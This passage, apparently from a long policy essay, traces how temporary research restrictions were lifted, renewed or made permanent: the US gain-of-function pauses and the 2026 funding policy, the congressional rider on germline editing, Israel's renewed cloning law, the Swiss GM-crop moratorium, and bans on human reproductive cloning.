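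The breadth of the definition affected which work stopped. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the dispute over the new rules, counts 40 suspended projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease. Officials had also stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen. By contrast, in 2014 the government had named three kinds of airborne virus, all of which could plausibly cause a pandemic.

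The 120-day deadline passed at the start of September 2025 with no new policy. The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order, and the government published it eight days later. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) divides the suspended work into two categories.

The first part is dangerous gain-of-function research proper, which can no longer receive federal money. An experiment falls into this category if it could seriously harm society and it aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, widening the range of hosts it can infect, helping it evade immunity or treatment, and bringing back an extinct agent. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images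 of natural molecules. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called this the first explicit prohibition on such research.

The second part is "potential" dangerous research, which could lead to one of those outcomes with more than a trivial likelihood. Agencies can fund it after a review:

1. The lead scientist declares in writing whether the work meets either definition.
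2. If it may, the scientist and a review group at the institution analyse the risks and benefits before applying.
3. If an agency is considering funding the proposal, they prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk, including any changes to the experiment.
4. A single independent body for the whole government makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
5. The agency decides, and the institution checks at least once a year that the scientist is keeping to the plan.

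This test is stricter than the one from 2017. The HHS committee could approve an experiment it knew to be dangerous if the benefits were good enough and the laboratory was competent. The new body is supposed to make sure that the experiment does not meet the definition of dangerous research, and a risk plan cannot be used to get permission for such research. The policy partly blurs this distinction, though, because possible benefits for medicines and vaccines should count in judging whether the harm to society is serious.

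That may be why people on both sides find the policy hard to predict. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of this research, told 虎嗅网 that it could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Other specialists warned in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that it would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against risky experiments, welcomed the policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he defended the case-by-case review of borderline work, arguing that no list could cover everything biologists might do.

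The prohibition applies only to federal money. The government concedes that stopping the research everywhere would require a new statute, a point the law firm Jones Day (2026) also highlights. The government does have some influence over private work, because institutions that take federal life-science money must report any such research they do with other funds, and they can lose federal support for up to five years if they break the rules.

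The new policy did not end the suspension. NIH explained in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that it would lift the suspension once agencies had issued their guidance and the independent body existed. This was consistent with the "implementation" condition of June 2025, but it added months to the wait. The body was due within 90 days, by 18 October 2026. The guidance was due by either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027, because the policy gives 120 days in one passage and 180 in another. NIH used the shorter period.

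In late November, Harvard Medical School still listed the flagged research as paused and told its scientists to watch for guidance. The pause therefore seems to have still been in force at the start of December 2026, nineteen months after the order. Even after it ends, the 40 projects may not regain funding, because each must first pass the review, and reviewers may find that some fall under the prohibition.

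### Whether the 2014 pause really ended

On paper, the 2014 pause ended as cleanly as any moratorium has. The government set a condition for lifting it and released the money the day it met that condition. Critics have disputed this account on two grounds.

Some critics say the review that replaced the pause was too weak to count as a resolution. Lipsitch and others objected because HHS did not name the members of its committee and published little about its reasoning. The total of three projects in four years might mean that few scientists were proposing dangerous work, that they had learned to avoid it, or that NIH was referring too few projects. Outsiders can't tell which, because NIH controlled the referrals and they could not see what it had held back. The advisory board's change of mind in 2023 suggests that the definition, at least, was part of the problem. The 2026 policy addresses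 some of these concerns by requiring the new body to report publicly every year and allowing it to audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists say their work raises no concern.

The opposite complaint is that the pause did lasting damage, because researchers who lost their funding moved to other subjects and did not return. This is plausible, especially for younger scientists, whose contracts are often shorter than the three-year pause. The pause was in effect permanent for anyone who left, but the field as a whole clearly survived. Only eleven projects stayed stopped throughout, and CIDRAP found scientists ready to restart in 2017.

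The restriction on gain-of-function research came back after it was lifted. Between January 2012 and the end of November 2026, a pause was in force for about 69 of the 178 months, or nearly two-fifths of the time. The pauses also grew broader, from one type of influenza to three kinds of virus and then to every agent that can cause disease.

The 2014 pause can still reasonably be called temporary, because it ended and for more than seven years scientists could get federal money for the same work if they passed a review. A different president imposed the 2025 halt, for different reasons and with a wider scope, so it is a new pause rather than an extension of the old one. The case does show that the length of a pause does not reliably predict whether the activity will stay permitted afterwards. The recombinant DNA rules loosened after years without a known accident, whereas the gain-of-function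 pause was followed by a pandemic whose origin people still dispute.

Congress had no part in the pause, so officials could lift it without a vote, and a later president could stop the funding again by signing an order. The new prohibition has no end date, but any future administration could also withdraw it without a vote.

In 2023, Matthew Barnett classed the 2014 moratorium among those that were lifted quickly. That was fair at the time, if three years counts as quick. Since July 2026, gain-of-function research has also partly fit his other group, because a suspension has become a funding ban for work that meets the new definition.

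## Bans renewed each time they expire: germline editing and gene technology

Researchers and officials could start and stop the gain-of-function pauses without a legislative vote, but some other restrictions on genetic technology expire unless legislatures renew them. Since December 2015, the US Congress has used each budget to bar the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of germline editing. Israel has been renewing a five-year law on cloning and germline change since 2004, and Switzerland has repeatedly renewed a five-year halt on growing genetically modified crops. None of the three legislatures has yet made its restriction permanent or let it lapse permanently.

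Germline editing means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so that any resulting child carries the change and can pass it on. Somatic editing alters other cells in a patient and affects only that patient. Many countries that forbid a pregnancy with an edited embryo allow laboratory work on embryos that are never implanted.

### Restraint without a global treaty

American officials put off germline work long before anyone could do it well. In 1985 the NIH committee that had grown out of the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA announced that it would "not at present" consider proposals to alter the human germline. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* notes that NIH's director, Francis Collins, was still citing this statement thirty years later, on 28 April 2015. NIH disbanded the committee in 2019, and no public body took over its review of proposals.

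Collins was responding to CRISPR, a method of cutting DNA at a chosen place that had made editing cheap and fairly precise. In March 2015 a group of scientists and lawyers urged colleagues not to try it in human reproduction until people had discussed the risks and ethics. The group included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter. A few weeks later a Chinese team reported the first edits to human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed to birth. In December an international summit in Washington concluded that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. Like the scientists of 1974, the organisers set conditions instead of a date, but theirs were much harder to meet because they included social agreement, which better containment cannot produce.

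No worldwide treaty backs these appeals. The closest is the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty on medicine and human rights, which binds only the states that have ratified it. *Genome Editing in Human Gametes and Embryos* attributes the convention's exclusion of changes to reproductive cells and embryos to the precautionary principle, under which a serious but scientifically uncertain risk can justify a legal duty to prevent it. Elsewhere, restraint depends on national rules of varying strength. A survey of 39 countries in *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* found that 25 banned human genome editing by law and four, including China, banned it by guidelines, which are easier to change and harder to enforce. Another nine countries had ambiguous rules.

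The weakness of guidelines became obvious in November 2018, when He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had altered CCR5, a gene that many strains of HIV depend on to enter cells, because the girls' father was infected. China had no criminal law against this. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* recounts that a Shenzhen court convicted He and two others in December 2019 under an article on practising medicine without a licence. The court sentenced He to three years in prison.

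China then tightened its law. Its Civil Code, adopted in May 2020, requires research on human genes and embryos to follow state rules and not to endanger health or violate ethics. An amendment to the criminal law, in force since 1 March 2021, made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. Governments condemned He Jiankui, and no other scientist is known to have produced an edited child since. His breach largely reinforced the restraint of the previous years, whereas the French nuclear test of 1960 helped to end a testing moratorium.

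South Africa came closest to a different course. Its National Health Act forbids manipulating genetic material "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being", and lawyers disagree over whether this ban also covers editing for other purposes. In 2024 the national research ethics council issued guidelines on heritable editing. *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law* calls the attempt to regulate such editing short-lived.

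### The American budget rider

The United States restricts germline editing through a rider, a provision attached to a spending bill, and has no statute that makes it a crime. Since December 2015, Congress has included the rider in the bills that fund the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as KFF Health News recounted in *There Are ‘Too Many Unintended Consequences’*.

To see why it works, one has to know how an American clinical trial begins. Anyone who wants to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo needs an investigational new drug application in effect at the FDA. An application normally takes effect thirty days after the agency receives it, unless the agency objects. If Congress had only refused the FDA money to review these applications, one might have taken effect by default while nobody was looking at it. The rider deals with this in two parts:

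- The FDA may not spend money on receiving an application for research in which someone intentionally creates or modifies a human embryo "to include a heritable genetic modification", in the wording that AAMC, the association of American medical schools, quotes.
- No such application may go into effect.

The agency therefore cannot approve a trial, refuse one on its merits, or tell a researcher which safety data are missing. A separate, older rider bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos, but privately funded laboratory work remains legal.

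The rider expires every year because it is part of an annual spending law. It applies to the FDA's funding for one fiscal year, from October to September, and Congress has to put it in the next bill to keep it. Drafters usually carry the text over, so the burden falls on anyone who wants it removed.

In May 2019, a Democrat-led subcommittee of the House of Representatives left the rider out of its draft bill, as Science reported in *House Spending Panel Drops U.S. Ban On Gene-Edited Babies* (2019). The subcommittee's chair, Sanford Bishop, said he had wanted to start a discussion of the technology. About two weeks later, on 4 June, the full Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment by Robert Aderholt, a Republican, that restored the rider. The committee adopted the amendment by voice vote but split 29 to 21 on the bill as a whole, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on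 human embryo gene editing research* (2019).

Aderholt argued that neither the ethics nor the science was ready and that there were "too many unknowns". The committee's Democratic chair, Nita Lowey, supported him reluctantly, complaining that the wording denied every application regardless of the individual case (Advisory Board, 2019). The American Society for Reproductive Medicine wanted the rider removed. Its spokesman, Sean Tipton, told Northwest Public Broadcasting that nobody would start producing edited babies if it lapsed, because researchers would still have to submit a protocol for the FDA to evaluate (*U.S. House Committee Votes To Continue Ban On Genetically Modified Babies*).

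Tipton was right about what repeal would do. But the FDA's mandate covers only whether a treatment is safe and effective, and many supporters of the rider also object to heritable change on moral grounds. Without the rider, those moral objections would have no formal place in the decision.

The rider also blocks a procedure that many people regard as different from editing. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have a little DNA of their own, and a mother with faulty mitochondria can pass severe disease to her children. In mitochondrial replacement, or mitochondrial donation, doctors move the nucleus of her egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria and fertilise it. Any child then has DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass on the donor's mitochondria. Interest in this procedure, not CRISPR, first prompted the rider. In OPB's *Oregon researchers frustrated by federal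 genetic testing block*, a research official at Oregon Health & Science University said his colleagues had been about to submit a study when Congress stopped them. Some scientists asked Congress to allow the procedure and keep the ban on direct editing, Scientific American reported, but the committee restored the old text in full.

The House passed its fiscal 2027 bill on 4 June 2026 with the rider included as Section 734, according to *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026). The Senate and the president must still agree. If they do, the provision will be in force more than ten years after its original expiry date of September 2016. That is long enough to call it permanent for practical purposes, although Congress has never had to say that it wants a permanent ban.

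### The dispute over a formal moratorium

Scientists who thought He had acted wrongly disagreed about what should happen next. The organisers of a second international summit, which opened in Hong Kong days after his announcement, said the risks were still too great for clinical trials. They also said it was time to define a responsible path towards such trials, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*.

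In March 2019 the geneticist Eric Lander and seventeen colleagues called in *Nature* for governments to pledge that they would allow no clinical use of germline editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide for itself. A government that wanted to permit a particular use would first give public notice, consult other countries for a time, explain its reasons, and make sure that its own society broadly agreed. Other governments could extend the halt or make it permanent. Laboratory research and somatic treatments would continue.

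Two signatories, Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, had helped to develop CRISPR, and Collins, at NIH, backed the plan. But BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reports that the field was divided. Berg signed, but Baltimore, who had led the organisation of both summits, did not want hard rules while the science was changing so quickly. Other critics thought a formal moratorium would add little to the laws most countries already had, and would not stop someone willing to work in secret, as He had done. The last objection applies equally to the standards the summit organisers preferred.

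The supporters also wanted different outcomes. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Moratorium on Germline Gains Momentum* acknowledges Lander's insistence that the moratorium was not the goal but a way to give the world time to decide how to proceed. The centre, which campaigns against heritable modification, supported his call because it believed careful deliberation would lead to a permanent ban. The national opt-out was meant to accommodate both positions by letting each country decide for itself after the fixed term. No group of governments adopted the plan, whose five-year term would have ended in 2024.

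On 27 May 2025, three bodies that represent researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. They had met scientists, bioethicists and others in Washington that March, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). Their reasons, set out by the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, or ISCT (2025), were that heritable editing has not been shown to be safe, that few cases need it while other therapies are advancing, and that there is no ethical consensus. Ten years might be enough to settle whether it is safe, but it is less clear how waiting would produce a consensus. BioNews notes in *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* that the call has no legal force and is meant to guide national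 legislatures.

The three bodies gave up little by asking for a moratorium, because their members mostly develop somatic treatments and a scandal over edited babies could damage that business. Other companies had begun to see heritable editing as a business. In 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie co-founded Manhattan Genomics in New York to correct disease-causing mutations in embryos. That October, Preventive, a San Francisco company led by the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington, announced about $30 million for research into whether heritable editing could be safe.

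The three bodies repeated their call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) and rejected claims that the technology was ready. American companies still face the rider, and the House's vote in June 2026 gave no sign that its members meant to loosen it. A company could look for a country with weaker rules, which is one reason scientists keep asking for an international halt.

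### Israel's temporary law

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, passed its law unanimously on 29 December 1998. According to BioWorld, the sponsor, Hagai Merom, was reacting to Dolly, the cloned sheep, and to rumours of attempts to clone people. The law forbids human reproductive cloning and the use of eggs or sperm with a deliberate, permanent genetic change to create a person. Anyone who does either can go to prison for four years.

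The Knesset's *Prohibition of Genetic Intervention (Human Cloning and Genetic Manipulation of Reproductive Cells)* (1999) treats germline editing less strictly than cloning. The health minister may permit specific kinds of germline change by regulation, if an advisory committee recommends it and the minister thinks human dignity will not suffer. There is no such exception for cloning. The law has an expiry date, but the same committee must also report every year on scientific and legal developments and advise on whether the prohibitions are still right.

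It set the term at five years to allow a public debate, and then extended it repeatedly:

- **2004, for five years.** The Knesset's science committee wanted a permanent law. The ministers of health and science insisted on another five-year term, according to Hayadan's *Ban on cloning for five years*, and won. By then the law had expired during the argument, as the journalist Tamara Traubman reported.
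- **2009, to May 2016.** The government asked for five years and the committee chose seven. Scientists had warned that a permanent law would discourage even research with no reproductive purpose, because people would fear having to abandon it halfway, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Anti cloning law renewed for 7 years*. The previous term had again run out before the renewal passed.
- **2016, to 23 May 2020.** Members voted 31 to 2 for a version that covered any cloning technology instead of listing methods, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset passes law against human cloning for next 4 years*.
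- **2020, to 29 May 2024.** This was the fourth renewal.

In a February 2024 bill, the Israeli government proposed extending the law by another five years, to 31 May 2029. It also wanted to extend the germline clause to other cells, because laboratories may eventually be able to create a person without an egg or sperm. If the Knesset agreed, the law, which was originally meant to last five years, will last thirty.

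In the bill's explanatory notes, the government defended renewal in unusual detail. It reported that the worldwide ethical debate remained unresolved and that neither the science nor the law of germline modification had changed since the last extension. It wanted protection for the children who might be born, safeguards against misuse, and answers to the ethical questions. But it argued against a permanent law because it thought a suitable method for treatment or research might appear within four or five years. It added that academics abroad had praised the requirement to debate the law again and actively decide whether to extend it.

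That praise is plausible, but the government is praising its own law. The reviews were evidently more than a formality, since the Knesset widened the cloning clause in 2016 and the advisory committee's advice led to the new proposal on other cells. Still, every change made or proposed in those years kept or extended the prohibitions. In Israel, the people who wanted the law to be temporary were mostly supporters of research. The Knesset's research centre noted in 2009 that members had introduced several private bills to remove the time limit. The expiry date was thus a compromise with scientists that let ministers keep a restriction while assuring researchers it was provisional.

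### The Swiss crop moratorium

Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on the commercial growing of genetically modified crops in a November 2005 referendum. Parliament has since extended it five times. The Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety explains in *Marketing of genetically modified organisms* that field trials and the sale of approved genetically modified food and animal feed remain legal.

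| Decision | New end date | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Referendum, 2005 | November 2010 | Farming free of genetic modification |
| First extension | 27 November 2013 | To let a national research programme finish |
| Second extension | End of 2017 | Settled as part of farm policy for 2014–17 |
| Third extension | End of 2021 | Doubts about growing modified and ordinary crops side by side |
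| Fourth extension | End of 2025 | Open questions about side-by-side farming, liability and new breeding methods |
| Fifth extension, June 2025 | End of 2030 | To avoid a legal gap while the government prepares a new law |

The government had a good case for the first extension. Soon after the referendum, it had started a research programme on the benefits and risks of modified plants, with results due in 2012. The Swiss Federal Council said in *Extension of moratorium "For GMO-free agriculture"* that it wanted the scientists to finish without political pressure. Every canton and the farmers' and consumers' organisations supported the extension, while researchers and some business groups opposed it. In *GMO-free agriculture*, the government promised that the rules for growing modified crops would be ready by the time the moratorium ended in 2013.

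In 2012 the programme's researchers reported no sign that modified crops were more dangerous to health or the environment than ordinary ones, though they expected only small economic benefits for Swiss farmers. Parliament extended the moratorium anyway. The reasons for keeping it then shifted from the crops' possible dangers to how farmers could keep them apart from other crops and whether anyone wanted them. In 2016 the government proposed confining modified crops to special zones. According to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements*, the government would develop a legal framework for this if consumers became more accepting and farmers showed a real interest, but farmers had little reason to become interested in crops they were not allowed to grow.

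Gene editing has made the question harder because breeders can now change a plant without adding DNA from another species. During the fourth extension, the lower house of parliament rejected proposals to exempt such plants and voted 144 to 27 for the moratorium, AgroPages reports in *National Council must report on coexistence and liability*. *Gene Technology Act* recounts that both houses eventually asked the government to propose, by mid-2024, a risk-based way of authorising new breeding methods. This would move at least some of the plants to graded rules.

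The government announced a special law for the new methods in September 2024 and planned to send it to parliament in early 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss GMO moratorium to be extended by two years*. A parliamentary committee thought a two-year extension would allow enough time for this work, but the government asked for five years and the committee agreed. The lower house then approved the longer term by 153 votes to 42, as blue News reported in *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. The official reason, according to Swissinfo, was that the new law would not be ready when the old term ran out. That was sensible, but the government had made much the same promise about 2013, and a five-year extension removes most of the pressure to keep it this time. If the moratorium runs to the end of 2030, it will have lasted twenty-five years.

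### How Britain opened a prohibition

Unlike the American rider, Britain's ban on clinics using eggs or embryos with altered DNA had no expiry date, but Britain made an exception to it for mitochondrial donation. In 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to allow, with its approval, techniques that prevent serious mitochondrial disease. After several scientific reviews and a public consultation, Parliament approved the exception in February 2015, ten months before Congress first passed its rider. The fertility regulator licenses the clinic and must also approve each patient's treatment. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight children born under this system.

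Britain's permanent prohibition therefore gave way to supervised use, while an American rider that expires every year has kept the same procedure out of clinics for a decade. The British prohibition came with a regulator that could examine applications and a legal route to permission based on evidence. The rider bars the FDA from examining applications and contains no comparable route. Israel's law has such a route for germline change, though a minister makes the decision.

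Opponents in Britain had worried that the exception would lead to the editing of embryos' main, nuclear DNA. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* also judged this likely. When the Newcastle births were announced ten years after the vote, using edited nuclear DNA in a pregnancy was still illegal.

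## Temporary bans made permanent: human reproductive cloning

On 24 February 1997, scientists at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh announced that they had cloned an adult mammal, a sheep called Dolly. Israel's parliament responded with a temporary law that it has renewed ever since. The news also led to temporary restrictions in the United States, and California later made its restriction permanent.

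The Roslin team used somatic cell nuclear transfer. A technician removes the nucleus from an egg, puts in the nucleus of an ordinary body cell, and gives the egg a jolt of electricity so that it starts to divide like an embryo. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would then transfer the embryo to a woman's uterus, and the child would have nearly the same genes as the person who supplied the body cell. In research cloning, scientists stop the embryo's growth after a few days and take stem cells from it. Almost everyone in the American debate opposed reproductive cloning, but they disagreed bitterly about research cloning.

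### A ban that was meant to expire

Eight days after the announcement, President Bill Clinton barred federal money for cloning human beings and asked privately funded scientists, universities and companies to observe a voluntary moratorium (White House, 1997). The biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO, endorsed the request within the month in *Support of Voluntary Moratorium* (1997). Its members had little reason to object, since none of them planned to offer reproductive cloning.

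Clinton had also asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission for advice, and it delivered *Recommendations of the Commission* (1997) on 9 June. The commissioners agreed that trying to create a child by cloning was unacceptable at that time because the technique was unsafe, but they did not agree that it would always be unacceptable. Some people worried about psychological harm to cloned children or damage to family life. The commissioners called these harms more speculative and wanted the country to debate them. They thought time was "an ally" because it would bring animal data and a fuller discussion.

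They therefore recommended a federal ban with a sunset clause of three to five years. Before it expired, an oversight body would report on the science and the ethics, and Congress would decide whether the ban was still needed. They also recommended that any state passing its own ban include a similar clause.

Clinton proposed a bill the same day. A draft in the files of the White House Domestic Policy Council gave the commission four and a half years to advise on whether to continue the prohibition. RAFI, a campaign group now called the ETC Group, complained that a five-year ban "is no ban at all". It predicted that the ban would expire at about the time commercial cloning became possible and leave the moral decision to another president and another Congress.

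### Why Congress never passed one

No member introduced Clinton's bill that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cloning*. In January 1998, Richard Seed, a Chicago scientist, said he intended to clone a human being and already had eight volunteers. Members of Congress responded with six more bills, and they kept trying to pass one for fifteen years.

| Bill or amendment | What it would have prohibited | Result |
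|---|---|---|
| Bond, Frist and Lott, 1998 | Creating cloned embryos for any purpose | Senate vote to proceed failed, 42 to 54 |
| Feinstein, 1998 | Transferring a cloned embryo to a uterus, for ten years | No vote |
| Weldon, 2001 | Creating cloned embryos for any purpose | Passed the House 265 to 162; no Senate vote |
| Greenwood amendment, 2001 | Reproductive cloning only | House rejected it, 178 to 249 |
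| Weldon, 2003 | Creating cloned embryos for any purpose | Passed the House 241 to 155; no Senate vote |
| DeGette, 2007 | Transferring a cloned embryo to a uterus | House rejected it, 204 to 213 |

Cloning for reproduction and cloning for medical research both begin with the creation of a cloned embryo. The President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002) explains why this made a law so hard to write. A ban on creating cloned embryos would also stop the research. A ban only on transferring them to a uterus would tacitly approve their creation and then in effect require scientists to destroy them or keep them frozen. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* recounts that opponents of embryo research called the second kind of bill "clone-and-kill".

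According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003*, biomedical researchers and the biotechnology industry backed the narrow bill in 1998, while anti-abortion groups and religious conservatives backed the broad one. Each side preferred no law to the other's. In July 2001 nearly every member of the House voted for a ban on at least one form of cloning, but reproductive cloning remained legal under federal statute.

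The cloning ban in Senator Dianne Feinstein's 1998 bill would have expired after ten years, but the later bills modelled on it had no sunset clause. Meanwhile, the FDA relied on its existing powers. In 1998 it told research institutions that anyone who wanted to clone a person needed its permission, and that it would refuse because of unresolved safety questions. Lawyers have doubted that the agency has this power, and nobody has tested it in court.

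### The conversion in California

Congress was unable to ban reproductive cloning, but in 1997 California became the first state to do so, with a five-year moratorium ending on 1 January 2003. According to *Cloning Californians* (Quintero, 2002), legislators wanted time to evaluate the medical, ethical and social implications, so they ordered the state's health department to set up an expert panel to advise them before the moratorium expired.

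The department took until December 1998 to appoint the twelve members, who came from medicine, genetics, law, religion, ethics and the biotechnology industry. They first met in May 1999 and published their report on 11 January 2002, which left the legislature almost a year to act, as the law had intended.

The committee unanimously recommended a new ban with no expiry date. It accepted that a later legislature could allow cloning if the evidence or people's views changed, but wanted "the burden of going forward" to fall on whoever sought the change. The prohibition would now stay in force until opponents won a vote to remove it, instead of lapsing with the moratorium unless supporters won a vote to keep it.

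One of the committee's members explained its reasoning to the US Senate a few weeks later. According to *Testimony of Prof. Henry T. Greely* (Greely, 2002), all twelve members thought the danger to any child was enough to justify prohibition. All of them also had concerns that would remain if cloning were safe, and a large majority would have banned it even then, but they could not agree on which of the other objections was compelling. The objections they considered included that a clone might feel less unique, that parents might expect too much of a child whose genes had already produced an accomplished adult, and that cloning would confuse family relationships.

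The members had planned a weaker measure only five months earlier. *State panel nixes cloning babies, favors stem cells* (Abate, 2001) reported that their mid-August 2001 draft, obtained by the San Francisco Chronicle, proposed extending the moratorium by five to ten years while researchers answered the safety and ethical questions. Safety was the leading argument in both versions, so it probably does not explain why the members dropped the time limit. A limit makes sense for people who are waiting for safety data, but most of these members expected to object whatever the data showed. Politics may have mattered too. The House had just voted to outlaw research cloning along with reproductive cloning, and the committee wanted to protect the research. A permanent ban on cloned babies was an easy way to show that the two kinds of cloning could be treated separately.

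The legislature considered two bills in 2002. The sponsors of SB 1557 first proposed extending the moratorium to 2005, then removed the end date and added research cloning. SB 1230 followed the committee's advice and permanently banned only reproductive cloning. The legislature passed SB 1230, and an enactment note in the California Code (2018) dates the new law to 1 January 2003, the day the moratorium was due to end. The law removed the deadline but continued the reviews by setting up a standing advisory committee and requiring annual reports on its work.

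Matthew Barnett had this pattern in mind when he wrote that some moratoria become indefinite bans. The moratorium lasted exactly as long as announced, and the state completed the review it had promised. The law required legislators only to reconsider the ban, so they could make it permanent without evading any exit condition.

The National Academies' *U.S. Policy-makers Should Ban Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) recommended a national ban on medical grounds alone, and took no position on whether cloning would be acceptable if it became safe. The panel wanted the ban reconsidered within five years, but only if there were compelling new data on safety and a national dialogue suggested that a review was warranted (Congressional Research Service, 2002). Without such a review, the ban would continue, whereas the law that the bioethics commission proposed in 1997 would have lapsed unless Congress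 renewed it.

### Ban or moratorium: the argument of 2002

President George W. Bush had by then appointed a new body, the President's Council on Bioethics, which reported in July 2002. Its seventeen members unanimously wanted a permanent ban on reproductive cloning. They argued that a moratorium might waste society's best chance to prohibit it before anyone had done it.

Seven members wanted to permit research cloning under regulation, seven wanted to ban it, and three wanted a moratorium. The seven who favoured a ban joined the three, producing a majority of ten for a four-year moratorium.

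The majority made several arguments:

- Experiments on animals could show within four years whether cloned embryos offered anything that adult stem cells or ordinary embryos did not.
- Creating human embryos only to use them up in research crossed a moral boundary, and the country had hardly debated it.
- Scientists would have a reason to help design good rules, because they would want rules in place when the moratorium ended. Without a halt they had little incentive to do so, and withholding federal money would not affect private laboratories.
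- A pause would show respect for the many Americans who thought the research deeply wrong, without telling patients that it would never happen.

They also specified that the moratorium should lapse after four years if Congress did nothing. California, by contrast, made its temporary ban on reproductive cloning permanent.

The biologist Elizabeth Blackburn, one of the seven in the minority, thought the plan was illogical. In a personal statement appended to the report of the President's Council on Bioethics, she argued that scientists could get the missing information only by doing the research the moratorium would stop. Animal studies couldn't replace it, because human diseases differ from their animal versions in specific ways. She also feared that the promised regulations might never emerge, so that opponents would get "a de facto ban" through delay after failing to legislate one. Janet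 Rowley, a geneticist, pointed out that Congress had already withheld federal money from embryo research for years. She thought this was why so little was known, and that four more years would prolong the ignorance.

Their suspicion had some basis in what their colleagues wrote. Gilbert Meilaender, a theologian in the majority, called a complete ban the optimal policy and hoped that the four years would persuade others to continue the prohibition indefinitely. He rejected the idea of using the moratorium to put regulations in place. Conservatives outside the council worried instead that the ban would not last. An analyst at Focus on the Family, a Christian campaign group, called the proposal "only a stopgap measure" in Christianity Today's *Cloning*.

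Congress adopted neither proposal, so nobody can be sure who was right. The lapse clause was a real protection, though, because a Senate that could not pass any cloning bill would probably have been unable to renew a moratorium that expired by default. The American budget rider on germline editing survives because members carry it over in a spending bill they have to pass, whereas the council's moratorium would have needed its own vote.

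In hindsight, a four-year halt would also have harmed research less than the minority feared. A team in Oregon first obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, seven years after the moratorium would have ended. But the minority could reply that science builds on earlier failures, so a halt would have delayed the result further.

### Prohibitions outside the United States

European governments went straight to a permanent ban. In January 1998, less than a year after the announcement of Dolly the sheep's birth, the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol to the Oviedo Convention that forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It permits no exceptions and has no expiry date. It came into force in March 2001 for the states that had ratified it.

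Attempts at a worldwide treaty failed for the same reason as the bills in Congress. In 2001, France and Germany proposed a ban on reproductive cloning alone. The United States and others insisted on prohibiting research cloning too, and the negotiators gave up on a binding text. In March 2005 the UN General Assembly instead adopted a declaration calling on members to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain prohibited reproductive cloning but licensed research cloning, so it voted against the declaration.

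Over thirty countries had banned every form of human cloning by 2005, according to The New Atlantis. Even more had banned reproductive cloning, since that count excludes countries such as Britain that prohibit only the birth of a clone. The same survey counted seven American states with total bans and ten, including California, that prohibited only reproductive cloning. More than half of the states had no law on the subject.

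### Why the prohibitions lasted

Safety explains why governments acted so quickly. In nearly every species studied by 2001, only about one cloned embryo in a hundred was born alive. Greely reported birth defects at ten times the normal rate, and some animals that seemed healthy at birth later developed problems such as sudden obesity. Nobody could responsibly have tried to clone a person. Poor results in animals justify a halt until the results improve, which the commission recommended in 1997, but they do not explain why legislators removed the time limits.

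Moral objections better explain why the bans became permanent. Polls in early 2001 found that about 90 per cent of Americans disapproved of human cloning, and most of the California committee would have kept the ban even if cloning were safe. In Herzog and Parson's terms, the bans began as a risk-management moratorium, but many supporters turned out to have a principled objection. They could vote for the same permanent law for different reasons, such as fear for the clone's sense of self or a belief that cloning offended God.

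But moral objection cannot be enough by itself. Many Americans also thought embryo research was deeply wrong, yet they never managed to ban it nationally because scientists, patients' groups and companies fought for it. Hardly anyone fought for reproductive cloning. Its would-be practitioners were people like Seed and Clonaid, a company linked to the Raelian religious movement. Clonaid claimed in December 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but never supplied proof. NNBW's *Scientists tell committee to end California's ban on human cloning* reports that the scientists who urged the state's committee to end the moratorium wanted cells and organs for treating disease. A law that allowed research cloning satisfied them, and after that no organised group had a reason to seek repeal.

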